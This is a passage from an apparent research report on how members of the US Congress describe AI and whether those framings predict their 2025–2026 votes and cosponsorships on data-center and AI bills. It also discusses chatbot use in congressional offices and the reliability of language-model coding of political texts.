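Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the Republican majority leader, talked instead about benefits, saying that tax revenue from a data center in his state had paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for local teachers. Speaker Johnson claimed that the bill protected communities while "keeping America on the cutting edge of AI development". Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee, promised that the bill was "only the beginning". He called Trump "out of touch" and reminded the House that the president had accused communities opposed to data centers of wanting to end up "backwards and poor".

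Evans combined the China-race and power-cost frames, Scalise told a story about local prosperity, and Pallone attacked the president, but all three supported the bill. Public opinion helps explain why support was nearly unanimous. In late August, a University of Massachusetts at Amherst poll of 1,000 people found that 65% would oppose an AI data center in their community, including 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. A yes vote let members of either party show concern without forcing a company or a state to do anything.

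The list of cosponsors, 35 Republicans and seven Democrats, is better evidence of who wanted to be associated with the bill. Many of the Republicans were in close races, among them Tom Barrett of Michigan, who had already advertised his vote against tax money for data centers. Evans's race was rated a toss-up, and Castor's district leaned slightly Republican after Florida redrew its map. Being in a close race seems to have distinguished the cosponsors from their colleagues at least as well as how they talked about AI.

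All three members who voted no had signed the August letter that warned of a larger catastrophe. So had 15 other Democrats with a vote in the House, and none of those 15 voted no. The vote record doesn't show why the three voted no. They may have thought the bill was too weak, as Democratic senators soon said it was, or they may have objected to anything that made it easier to keep building data centers.

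September 16 was also the last day the House expected to meet before the election. Two days later, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the midterms. About 100 Democrats had wanted Johnson to keep members in Washington to work on AI safeguards, but the House never voted on their request.

### The Senate vote, 57 to 43

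On September 17 Husted asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected. Heinrich then asked for unanimous consent to pass his own bill, which would require data centers to pay for the grid equipment they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) quotes both sides at length.

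Husted argued that if people think every data center will raise their bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground". He presented lower bills as a means of winning the race. Heinrich answered that if the technology companies need new facilities and more energy, "they should pay for it", and he wanted a law "with real teeth". Counting uses of the power-cost frame would make the two speeches look similar, although Husted was trying to pass the bill and Heinrich was stopping it.

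*Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the news service Punchbowl on the choice Democrats faced. They could block a bill that nearly every House Democrat had supported the day before, or give Husted a victory on the main issue in his campaign against Sherrod Brown, the Democrat trying to return to the Senate. Democrats denied that politics influenced their decision.

Thune then forced a recorded vote. On September 30 the Senate voted 57 to 43 for cloture on the motion to proceed, three short of the 60 votes needed. The vote was on whether to begin considering the bill, two steps before any vote on passage. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* attributes the result to Democrats who argued that the bill didn't go far enough, and the Senate's list of votes confirms the tally.

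Four Democrats voted yes: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Klobuchar, and both senators from Georgia, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. All 53 Republicans, including Paul and Hawley, also voted yes, for a total of 57 votes in favor. The other Democrats and the two independents who caucus with them, including Sanders, voted no.

Georgia stood out for good reasons. Voters there had removed two Republicans from the state utility commission in 2025 after a campaign about power bills, and Ossoff was up for re-election. Those reasons don't apply to Hassan or Klobuchar, who weren't defending Senate seats that autumn. Klobuchar was negotiating the AI safety draft with Cruz and Thune at the time and may have wanted to keep their goodwill, though this is a guess.

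In the debate before the vote, each side told constituents that it was the one protecting them from higher bills. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that Thune called the bill "common sense" and accused Democrats of wanting to "deny Republicans another win in an election year". Husted said it was "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless" and "another hollow messaging bill". He said Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim".

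Husted's claim is hard to defend. Regulators would have had up to two years to decide and could then have done nothing, and even a state that adopted the standard would have prevented some future increases, not cut existing bills. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told Roll Call that the bill was useful as a sign of support for what states were already doing but would have limited direct effect. Her assessment supports Schumer's description, but it doesn't show that blocking the bill helped anyone, since Heinrich's stronger version could not get past Republican objections.

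Thune's charge about the election is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Heinrich had introduced his mandatory bill over the summer, and on the day the House voted, he issued a statement that the House bill did "nothing to meaningfully address the rising costs". Readers could have predicted his vote two weeks later from that statement, but not from its subject alone, which Husted was also talking about, or from how House Democrats voted. Democrats also had different choices in the two chambers. House Democrats voting together could have denied the bill the two-thirds it needed that day, but Republican leaders could then have brought it back under the ordinary rules, which require only a simple majority. In the Senate, 41 senators could block the bill and hope for a stronger one.

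Democratic senators therefore voted differently from House Democrats on the same text. Roll Call counted the September 30 vote as the Senate's second rejection of the bill. Only Heinrich had objected the first time, so this vote was the first evidence that nearly all his Democratic colleagues would join him. Senators then left Washington to campaign.

### Votes after the election

The Senate resumed voting on November 9. Congress's membership was largely unchanged because people elected in November, apart from the winners of special elections, do not take their seats until January. By December 1 senators had held 26 more recorded votes. Eighteen were on judges, one was on withdrawing American forces from hostilities with Iran, and seven were on a bill whose title concerns the taxation of damages for sexual misconduct.

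None of the official descriptions mentions AI, superintelligence or data centers. That is good evidence that the Senate didn't vote on the measures by Sanders, Kennedy or Hawley, but weaker evidence that it didn't vote on smaller provisions. On November 18 senators voted 69 to 27 to replace the whole text of the tax bill with a substitute by Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. After such a substitution, a bill's title may describe only part or none of what senators are voting on.

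The annual defense authorization, which Congress usually uses to limit sales of advanced chips to China, had not come to a vote in the Senate either. In 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version, but negotiators later removed it. On July 14, 2026, a motion to begin debate on the 2027 version received 50 votes to 46, again short of the 60 it needed. The Senate's list shows no other recorded vote on the bill through December 1, although the House passed its own version in July. Senators had therefore cast no recorded vote on chip exports as part of that bill in 2026, while members of both parties kept describing AI as a race with China.

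Bills that have not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but their cosponsors do not carry over.

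## Congressional texts written and coded by language models, 2025 and 2026

A language model may now have drafted the press releases that researchers study, and another model may classify how those releases frame AI. Both practices spread in 2025 and 2026, just as members began casting recorded votes on AI. Drafting with models affects what a release's framing reveals about the member, and researchers' trust in the frame counts depends partly on the use of models to code them.

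### Chatbots in congressional offices

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the defense bill with a summary that contained the words "Claude responded:". A staff member had pasted in a chatbot's answer, including the time stamp, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Luna replied that "most staff use it."

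The *Post* interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members, and found offices using chatbots for speeches, news releases, hearing questions and amendments. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use. House guidance forbids staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information or letting it finalize legislation, but nobody the *Post* asked knew of anyone the House or Senate had formally disciplined.

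Offices mostly set their own limits on AI use. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, bars her staff from using AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and her office runs unannounced checks. The press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, won't use it for anything in Fields's name. A former senior Republican aide described his office as "a free-for-all". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who wants strict rules on AI, said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026) that he sometimes asks Claude to help him "craft a phrase that I'm just not landing".

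In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the firm Penta Group, 40% said they used AI to write and edit statements, memos and reports, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. More Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%) used AI daily. The survey covered the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so these figures are not specific to Congress.

### Em-dashes in 146,239 press releases

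Interviews can't show how much congressional writing has changed. Czuma looked for a trace that chatbots tend to leave, the long dash with no space on either side. It used to be uncommon in press releases because keyboards have no key for it and Associated Press style calls for spaces around it. Czuma preregistered the study, depositing his plan in a public registry before calculating the main results.

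| Year | Unspaced em-dashes per 1,000 characters | Releases with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.100 | 12.9% |
| 2022 | 0.104 | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 0.105 | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 0.116 | 14.7% |
| 2025 | 0.217 | 24.8% |

At these rates, about one in five releases of median length would have contained such a dash in 2021, if none had more than one. By 2025 there was about one dash for every two releases.

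Czuma found that 75.6% of the 262 offices with at least ten releases in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2025 used the dash more in the later period. New members don't explain the increase, because the rate also rose from 0.103 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025 among 224 offices with releases in every year. Hyphens stayed about as common as before, so software converting hyphens to dashes doesn't explain it either.

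Czuma still calls the finding exploratory, because the cleaning left in more dashes from the releases' opening city lines than his plan allowed. These dashes probably matter little. Most had spaces around them, so they weren't in the main count, and they were most common in 2021, before the increase. Ignoring the first 120 characters of every release barely changed the result.

The choice of average matters more because Czuma had decided that only a rise of at least 1.5 times between the two periods would count as important. Pooling all the text gives 1.55 times, but averaging the yearly rates gives 1.43, and the plan didn't specify which to use. The doubling in 2025 is clear with either method.

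The cause is less certain. A new Congress and a new administration began in January 2025, and new staff may have brought a new style. However, the use of em dashes grew about 1.9 times in both parties' continuing offices, which doesn't fit with the Republicans' return to power being the cause. The word "underscore", which chatbots also use often, was already spreading in 2023 and 2024. This evidence can't show which releases a model helped write, since some people like em dashes and anyone can delete them.

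### A detector run on the Congressional Record

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the entire *Congressional Record* and the text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a given document. Pangram classified 25% of the *Record*'s documents from the most recent three months as AI-generated.

Most of that was not debate. Pangram classified 26% of the Extensions of Remarks, where members insert tributes and commentary they never deliver, as largely AI-written, but only about 3% of floor speeches. Including speeches written partly with AI would nearly double the figure for speeches. Decker didn't scan newsletters or press releases, so the 25% figure doesn't cover the messages constituents receive.

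Detectors also flag human writing by mistake, and Decker reports no check of his own for this. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues tested their detector on documents from before ChatGPT. It flagged 2.4% of British parliamentary statements from 2021 as having at least one AI-written paragraph, presumably all wrongly, and 15.5% of those from early 2026. A similar test on the *Record* would show how much of Decker's 25% to discount.

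Decker then had Claude rate each text on five scales, including economic policy, social policy and partisanship. Within both parties, Claude rated AI-written text in the *Record* as more socially progressive than other text, by about 30% of the gap between the parties, even after Decker controlled for the member's ideology. He found a smaller effect in bills, which came from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. He suspects the causes are AI companies' house style and the kinds of documents that offices use chatbots to write.

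Another possibility is that the rating is biased. Claude may have written some of these texts, and it could rate its own phrasing as more progressive than people would. Human coders who didn't know which texts Pangram had flagged could test this. Decker withdrew his result that staff carry their AI habits from one office to the next after finding an error in his analysis.

### What a model's wording reveals about a member

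An aide might ask a chatbot for a press release about a data center bill and send out a draft that says the bill will keep America ahead of China. A researcher would record that the release framed the bill as part of a race with China, even though nobody in the office had weighed that framing against one about power costs.

The usual reply is that staff wrote members' press releases before chatbots existed, and that the office still approves what it publishes and has to answer for it. This is a good reply if the aim is to forecast votes, because a frame that an office merely accepts can predict them as well as one it invented, provided that offices reject drafts that clash with the member's position. But Luna's amendment shows that an office can approve a text without reading it.

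It would be a greater problem if members who disagree accepted the same stock wording. Their frame shares would become more alike, and a forecast needs the differences within each party to beat the party baseline. Decker found that AI-assisted speeches refer less often to specific bills, or to anything specific, which is some evidence of convergence. Some offices may avoid this by giving a chatbot the member's old statements, as one Democratic aide told the *Post* his office was exploring. That would preserve the member's individual style, but the chatbot might also repeat positions the member has dropped. Several Republicans changed how they talked about data centers within months in 2026, and a chatbot working from their 2025 statements could have missed the change.

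Copilot will not write criticism of parties or politicians, so an office that switched to it might attack the other party less often without having become more moderate. The number of messages may also become less informative. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI told the *Post* that the office could produce far more opinion articles under looser limits.

Neither Czuma nor Decker measured frames. A useful test would be whether an office's frames predict its member's votes less well after the office starts using chatbots.

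### How a model assigns frames

Model coding usually takes four steps.

1. The researcher writes a codebook that defines each frame and gives rules for difficult cases.
2. A program sends the model one text at a time, with the codebook and a fixed format for the answer.
3. The researcher sets the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so that it gives nearly the same answer each time.
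4. People code a sample of the texts from the same codebook, and the researcher compares the two sets of labels.

The instructions can be very short. To rate tweets on a left-to-right scale, Le Mens and Gallego told the model that a member of Congress had written the text, gave it the scale and asked it not to explain its answer. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters. The best models were about as accurate as the average of four people's ratings.

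Because people also disagree when they code texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared disagreement between models and people with disagreement among people. It had 13 models and three political scientists code texts from 13 published articles using the same codebooks.

### Where model coders go wrong

The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's texts took a certain position more often than another's, once with the models' labels and once with the original human labels. The conclusions differed for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest. For some models the figure was above 65% on tasks that included classifying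 frames and ideology. The most common mistake was missing a real difference.

In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did show one, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The best models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026.

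The wording of the prompt also affects the results. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined comments on German parties' TikTok videos. Splitting one question about hostility to immigrants into two lowered the share of comments labeled anti-immigrant by 7 to 10 percentage points. Every model also found more such comments under videos from the center-right CDU/CSU than under those from the far-right AfD, while human coders found roughly equal rates across the parties.

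Party names also change how models code text. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models code 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, both without a party label and with each of four parties' names. Attaching the Greens' name made the models 13.9 points more likely to call a statement positive about immigration, and attaching the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. The names of the center-left and center-right parties also affected the models' coding, whereas human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

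Researchers can hide a speaker's party from the model by removing names and parties before coding, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) did. This is harder with congressional press releases, which are full of members' names.

Language models also have trouble with subtle positions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models lean toward neutral labels, which makes opinion look less polarized than it is. Others err in a different direction, so switching models halfway through a project can reverse its result. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), model and human labels agreed on strongly partisan topics. On election coverage, two models given no examples produced labels that showed a link between tone and perceived ideology, but human labels didn't show one. AI had no clear party positions for most of the years since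 2017, so models may make the same mistake when labeling texts about it.

Language models can fabricate evidence when they search documents for it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found made-up content in 12 of 40 answers to questions about documents, including several fabricated quotations. The 2025 LessWrong scores for members of Congress relied on quotes that Claude gathered, so they could include fabricated quotes too. A program can catch a fabricated quotation by searching the source for the exact words, but this doesn't catch real quotations taken out of context.

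*Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) warns that once a company retires a model, other scholars can't replicate the coding done with it. Researchers who code 2025 releases with one model and 2026 releases with its successor could also mistake the change of model for a change in Congress. They can avoid this by using a model they can download and keep, or by recoding every year's texts whenever they switch.

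### When 10% of the labels are wrong

Suppose each party issues 1,000 press releases about AI. The China-race frame appears in 600 of the Republican releases and 300 of the Democratic ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a model labels all 2,000 releases with 90% accuracy, the measured gap depends on which 200 releases it mislabels.

If the errors are random, the model misses 60 of the 600 Republican releases that use the frame and wrongly adds 40 of the 400 that don't, for a total of 580. The same arithmetic gives 340 for Democrats. In general, if the true share is *p* and a fraction *e* of labels is wrong at random, the measured share is

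*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

With *e* = 0.1, every difference shrinks to 80% of its true size. The table compares this with two cases in which the model makes 100 errors for each party, all in one direction.

| Which labels are wrong | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| A random 10% | 58% | 34% | 24 points |
| Frame added for Republicans, missed for Democrats | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
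| Frame missed for Republicans, added for Democrats | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

A model that associates Republicans with talk of China could produce the third row. It could also show a gap between the parties where none exists. If both parties used the frame in 45% of their releases, the same errors would give 55% for Republicans and 35% for Democrats.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found the same pattern in a simulation of 10,000 records with a true effect of 1.0. Labels with 15% random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94% accurate, but whose errors fell mostly on one group, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. They also used eight models to recode a study of whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, and labels from two of them reversed its finding.

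Random labeling errors do more damage to a forecast of votes within one party, especially when the frame is rare. In a hypothetical group of 200 House Republicans, 40 mainly use the harms frame. Half of those 40 vote against a bill to override state AI laws, compared with 10% of the other 160, a gap of 40 points. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the "harms" label goes to 36 of the 40 members who mainly use that frame and 16 of the 160 who don't. About 38% of the members labeled "harms" vote no, compared with 11% of everyone else, so the errors alone shrink the gap by a third, to 27 points.

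Human labels can correct some of this. In the third row of the table, a researcher could hand-code 100 random releases from each party and find that the model overstates the Republican share by about 10 points and understates the Democratic share by about the same amount. Correcting for those errors brings the gap back to about 30 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The 200 hand-coded releases alone would give a margin of about 13 points, so the model's labels still make the estimate more precise.

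Baumann and colleagues tested more elaborate versions of this correction on real tasks. These reduced false findings, but researchers missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than when they simply mixed human and model labels. Using human labels alone was often best, though with 1,000 of them about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong.

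## Whether AI frames predict AI votes

Nobody has yet established whether the way members of Congress describe AI predicts how they vote on it. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared members' statements about AI with their AI votes or cosponsorships. Party alone also correctly predicts how nearly every member voted on most AI votes, which leaves little for their descriptions of AI to explain. The main exception is an energy bill that passed after the November 2026 election and split the Democrats. The evidence that members' descriptions of AI predicted their votes on that bill is mixed.

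The closest existing work, *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, matched state AI bills to roll calls in LegiScan, a database of legislative votes. It used party and ideology to predict those votes, not anything the legislators had said. Co-author Chinnu Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that the study was "already dated" because its data end in 2022.

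### The test

A fair test asks whether a member's words improve a forecast that already uses the other things known about the member. Let *p* be the probability that member *i* votes yes on bill *j*. A logistic regression, the kind of model that Chueri and Törnberg used for speeches about work, would be

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = αⱼ + βⱼ·Partyᵢ + γⱼ·Ideologyᵢ + δⱼ·Frameᵢⱼ + θⱼ·Localᵢ.

- **α** is the bill's general popularity. In a model with no other terms, the House vote of 417 to 3 on data center costs would give α = ln(417/3), or about 4.9.
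- **Party** is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat.
- **Ideology** is the member's place on a scale such as DW-NOMINATE, calculated from votes in earlier Congresses. A score for the current Congress could include the very vote that the model is trying to forecast.
- **Frame** is the share of the member's AI messages that use a given frame, counting only messages sent before the vote. A model can have one such term for each frame.
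- **Local** stands for conditions at home, such as data centers built or planned nearby, the rise in household electricity prices, the closeness of the member's next race and campaign money from AI companies. Each would have its own coefficient.

The coefficients can differ between bills because a yes vote may mean stricter rules on one bill and looser rules on another. To get a single estimate of δ, a researcher has to recode the votes so that 1 always means a vote for stricter rules.

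A frame can change a member's chance of voting yes without changing the predicted vote. On September 30, 2026, four of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted to take up the data center bill. A forecast based only on party therefore gives each of them an 8.5% chance of voting yes, or −2.37 on the logit scale. Suppose δ for the power-cost frame were 4. A senator whose power-cost share was 30 percentage points above the caucus average would gain 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, for a total of −1.17, or a 24% chance. That is nearly three times the chance based on party, but the predicted vote is still no. The share would have to be about 59 points above average to make the chances even. Researchers should therefore compare the predicted probabilities as well as the number of votes predicted correctly.

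The usual method of fitting the model would also fail on the same vote. All 53 Republicans voted yes, so the estimate of β would grow without limit during fitting. The researcher can penalize very large coefficients or fit the model to Democrats only.

Finally, the researcher should fit the model to earlier votes, with and without the frame term, and compare how well each version forecasts later votes. The test should use later votes because, with enough frames to choose from, some combination will fit any past vote.

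### Counting the errors

Proportional reduction in error (PRE) is the share of a baseline's mistakes that a better forecast removes:

PRE = (E₀ − E₁) / E₀,

where E₀ is the number of members the baseline gets wrong and E₁ is the number the new forecast gets wrong. One common baseline guesses that everybody votes with the larger side. For this question the party baseline is more demanding, because it guesses that each member votes with the majority of the member's own party.

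Guessing that every member voted yes on the House's data center vote is right for 417 of 420 members. Guessing by party gives the same result, since most members of both parties voted yes. A perfect forecast from members' words would correct all three errors, a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of 100%, but would raise accuracy only from 99.3% to 100%. Such a forecast could correct at most one error on the Senate's 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium on state AI laws, and two on the House's 409–2 vote on the Take It Down Act. Across the three votes, guessing that everyone voted yes gives six errors in 931 individual votes.

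The Senate's 57–43 vote on data center costs looks more promising as a test of whether frames predict votes, but party already predicts nearly all of it. Guessing that every senator voted yes gives 43 errors, while guessing by party gives only four, a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of 91%. The four errors are the Democrats who voted yes, two of them from Georgia.

To reduce the number of errors, a frame would have to pick out a group of Democrats most of whom voted yes, because changing the forecast for the whole group to yes would add an error for each member who voted no. Only four Democrats voted yes, so the group could have at most seven members. Electricity bills were a major campaign issue that September, so many more than seven Democratic senators were probably talking about them.

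Geography would have predicted the vote better. Forecasting yes for both Georgia senators removes two of the four errors made by forecasting from party, a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of 50%. But such a rule is easy to find once the result is known, and it would have to predict other votes to be strong evidence.

### The vote that split the Democrats

The nearly 500-page Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would mainly speed up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects. But Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to building AI infrastructure. The bill would also direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Martin Heinrich's office estimated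 the data centers' share of transmission costs at about $55 billion over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*.

The Senate attached all this to the tax bill whose text it replaced on November 18. It had voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on November 9, and passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. The House agreed on December 1 by 249 to 176, with Republicans voting 202 to 11 in favor and Democrats 165 to 46 against, according to Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026), a page on a vote-tracking website. KBFT's *Roll Call* (2026) gives the same split. The one independent, Kevin Kiley, voted yes, and the table counts him with the Republicans.

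| Vote | Result | Errors from guessing the larger side | Errors from party | PRE from party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, House, April 2025 | 409–2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Budget bill with state-law moratorium, House, May 2025 | 215–214 | 214 | 2 | 99% |
| Removing the moratorium, Senate, July 2025 | 99–1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Data center costs, House, September 2026 | 417–3 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Data center costs, Senate, September 2026 | 57–43 | 43 | 4 | 91% |
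| Energy bill, Senate, November 9, 2026 | 73–25 | 25 | 22 to 24 | 4% to 12% |
| Energy bill, Senate, November 19, 2026 | 62–33 | 33 | 17 | 48% |
| Energy bill, House, December 1, 2026 | 249–176 | 176 | 57 | 68% |

The November 9 figure is a range because two senators didn't vote and the totals don't show their parties. The November 19 figure assumes that the 15 Democrats reported as voting yes include any independents who voted yes.

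Predicting from party alone how members voted gives about 110 errors across the eight votes, and nearly nine in ten of them are on the energy bill. If members' descriptions of AI can improve on those predictions, the improvement should show up on that bill.

One set of statements predates these votes, a list of about 20 members who seemed to take human-level AI seriously, compiled with the help of language models. In the Senate, the list predicts votes surprisingly well. The only Republicans who voted against the bill on November 19 were Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who are also the only two Republican senators on the list with any worry about safety. The probability of picking those two by chance from the roughly 49 Republicans who voted is less than one in a thousand. Forecasting no for both of them reduces the errors from forecasting by party alone from 17 to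 15, a PRE of 12%.

This pattern is weak evidence because it was noticed after the vote, when other patterns could have been found too. The two senators may not have been thinking about AI. South Dakota, for example, has nine tribal nations, and the bill limits tribes' power to protect sacred sites. The worry also predicted little in the vote ten days earlier. Of the five worried senators on the list, Rounds and Bernie Sanders voted no, but Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy did not.

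Among House Democrats, the list doesn't predict votes any better than party does. All seven House Democrats on it were worried about safety, and all seven voted no, as their party affiliation alone would predict. Of the 211 House Democrats who voted, 46 voted yes, so even if words had nothing to do with the vote, seven picked at random would all have voted no about 17% of the time.

Frames sometimes match votes in individual cases. Ritchie Torres of New York, who in 2025 described superintelligence as a prize for the country that reached it first, voted yes, and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, who had called it a threat to humanity, did not. But the 46 also include Jared Golden of Maine and Henry Cuellar of Texas, who often side with Republicans on other subjects. The ideology term would probably account for their votes without the frames.

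### Obstacles and ways around them

The first difficulty is the small number of roll calls. The eight roll calls cover only four bills and involve mostly the same people, so they contain much less information than the thousands of individual votes suggest. State legislatures offer more bills. Parinandi and his co-authors studied 181, and a researcher could add newer ones and collect what the legislators said before voting. Newer data matter because Jacobson and colleagues found that the parties' early agreement on AI narrowed as the debate developed.

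Party leaders also choose which bills get votes, often with elections in mind. The Associated Press's *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026) describes how Senate Republicans reserved one of the last votes before the campaign for Jon Husted's data center bill, and paired it with a measure that combined a ban on members buying individual stocks with voter identification rules. Both failed. Leaders who want to make the other party look bad will choose bills that divide the chamber by party, and party best predicts votes on those bills. Blum reported that an energy bill like the one that passed was less likely next year under Democratic control, so the votes researchers can study also depend on who won the election.

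Researchers can study actions that members can take without leaders' permission, such as cosponsoring a bill or signing a discharge petition. A discharge petition brings a bill to the House floor if 218 members sign it, and the signatures are public.

A third difficulty is that members vote on AI provisions as part of larger bills. *Roll Call 145* (2025), the House Clerk's official record of the vote on the 2025 moratorium, describes the question only as passage of the "One Big Beautiful Act". The energy bill illustrates the problem better because senators explained their votes. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Jeff Merkley of Oregon both supported making data centers pay their own energy costs but voted against advancing the legislation. Baldwin objected to weaker protection for water and for tribal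 and local powers, and Merkley objected to the help for fossil fuels. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had his own bill to keep data center costs off household bills, voted no partly over an offshore wind project. Maggie Hassan, who had voted for the weaker data center bill in September, also voted no.

The best remedy is a vote on an amendment that isolates the AI provision. The 99–1 vote did this, but only after the collapse of a compromise that might have divided senators. Without such a vote, a model of votes on the energy bill needs to include what members wrote about tribes, pipelines and rivers as well as AI.

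Some frames support opposite votes. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson's office promised in *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) that companies, rather than families, would pay to power data centers. Chuck Schumer wanted the same thing but called the bill "a fraud, plain and simple", the Associated Press reported. The China-race frame also supports opposite votes. After leading the fight to remove the moratorium, Maria Cantwell said in a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee that the vote would help Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", which supporters of the moratorium said they wanted too.

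Recording the remedy along with the frame would help. For example, a coder could mark whether a message about power bills asks for a binding or a voluntary rule, which would have separated Schumer from Husted. But the more precisely the code describes a bill, the more the test compares members' stated positions with their votes. That comparison is useful, but it no longer tests frames. Members who took the same position on the moratorium also used different frames. The Republicans who opposed it argued variously that it would spread deepfakes, endanger jobs and override the states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

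Silent members create a different kind of error. NOTUS could classify only 48% of members. Suppose a forecast based on members' statements corrected half of the party baseline's errors among members who had spoken. If the baseline's errors were spread evenly across speaking and silent members, the PRE for all of Congress would be about 24%. It would be lower if the members who break with their party are also the quiet ones, as Grimmer's study of senators suggests. Researchers should keep silent members in the model, with a term that marks them as silent, and report the result for all members.

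The last obstacle is circular coding. NOTUS counted sponsored bills as well as statements when it labeled members "critical" of AI. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats sound worried about AI and 50 don't, and 20 in each half have sponsored or cosponsored a bill for stronger safeguards. Sounding worried then doesn't predict backing a bill, because 40% of each half did so. But if either words or bills count, the critical group has 70 members, made up of the 50 who sound worried and the 20 others who backed a bill. Of these 70, 40 backed a bill, or 57%, compared with none of the remaining 30. The label appears to predict support for these bills very well, but only because that support is part of how the label is defined.

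Counting bills was a reasonable way for NOTUS to describe members' attitudes. But a study that predicts votes or signatures should label members from their words alone, using coders who don't know how the members voted. It should also leave out messages that announce the bill in question, because a press release headed "I am cosponsoring" already states the outcome the study is trying to predict.

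### Cosponsorship as the outcome

Cosponsorship varies more than near-unanimous votes do. Based on the parties' sizes in December, about 16% of House Republicans and 3% of House Democrats cosponsored the data center bill, which nearly all House members voted for. Guessing that nobody cosponsored it produces 42 errors, and knowing members' parties doesn't reduce that number because most members of both parties didn't cosponsor. The way members describe AI could therefore correct up to 42 errors, compared with three when predicting the vote.

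The available statements don't explain many of them, and the cosponsors' close races, which belong in the model's local term, may explain more.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, led by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is harder to match to a single frame. According to Steptoe, it would halt data center construction until Congress passed laws requiring federal safety review of AI products, sharing AI's economic gains with workers, and preventing data centers from raising energy costs or harming the environment. Members could therefore cosponsor it while using the catastrophe, harms, jobs or power-cost frame. NOTUS noted that Sanders once captioned a video "Is AI inherently bad? Of course not", so a program that scores tone could misclassify him as a moderate on AI.

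Comparing members' words with the bills they lead gives mixed results too. The descriptions of the bills below come from Steptoe's tracker.

| Member | How the member has described AI | A bill the member leads |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Barr (R) | A matter of competitiveness, security and China | Limits on American investment in China, including in AI |
| Gregory Meeks (D) | A field in which America must lead, and a reason not to sell China chips | Limits on sales of the most advanced chips |
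| Brett Guthrie (R) | An arms race with China | Children's safety online |
| Jon Husted (R) | A race that high power bills could lose | Age checks for chatbots |
| Mike Rounds (R) | A tool that could help create new pandemics | Medicare payment for services that use algorithms |

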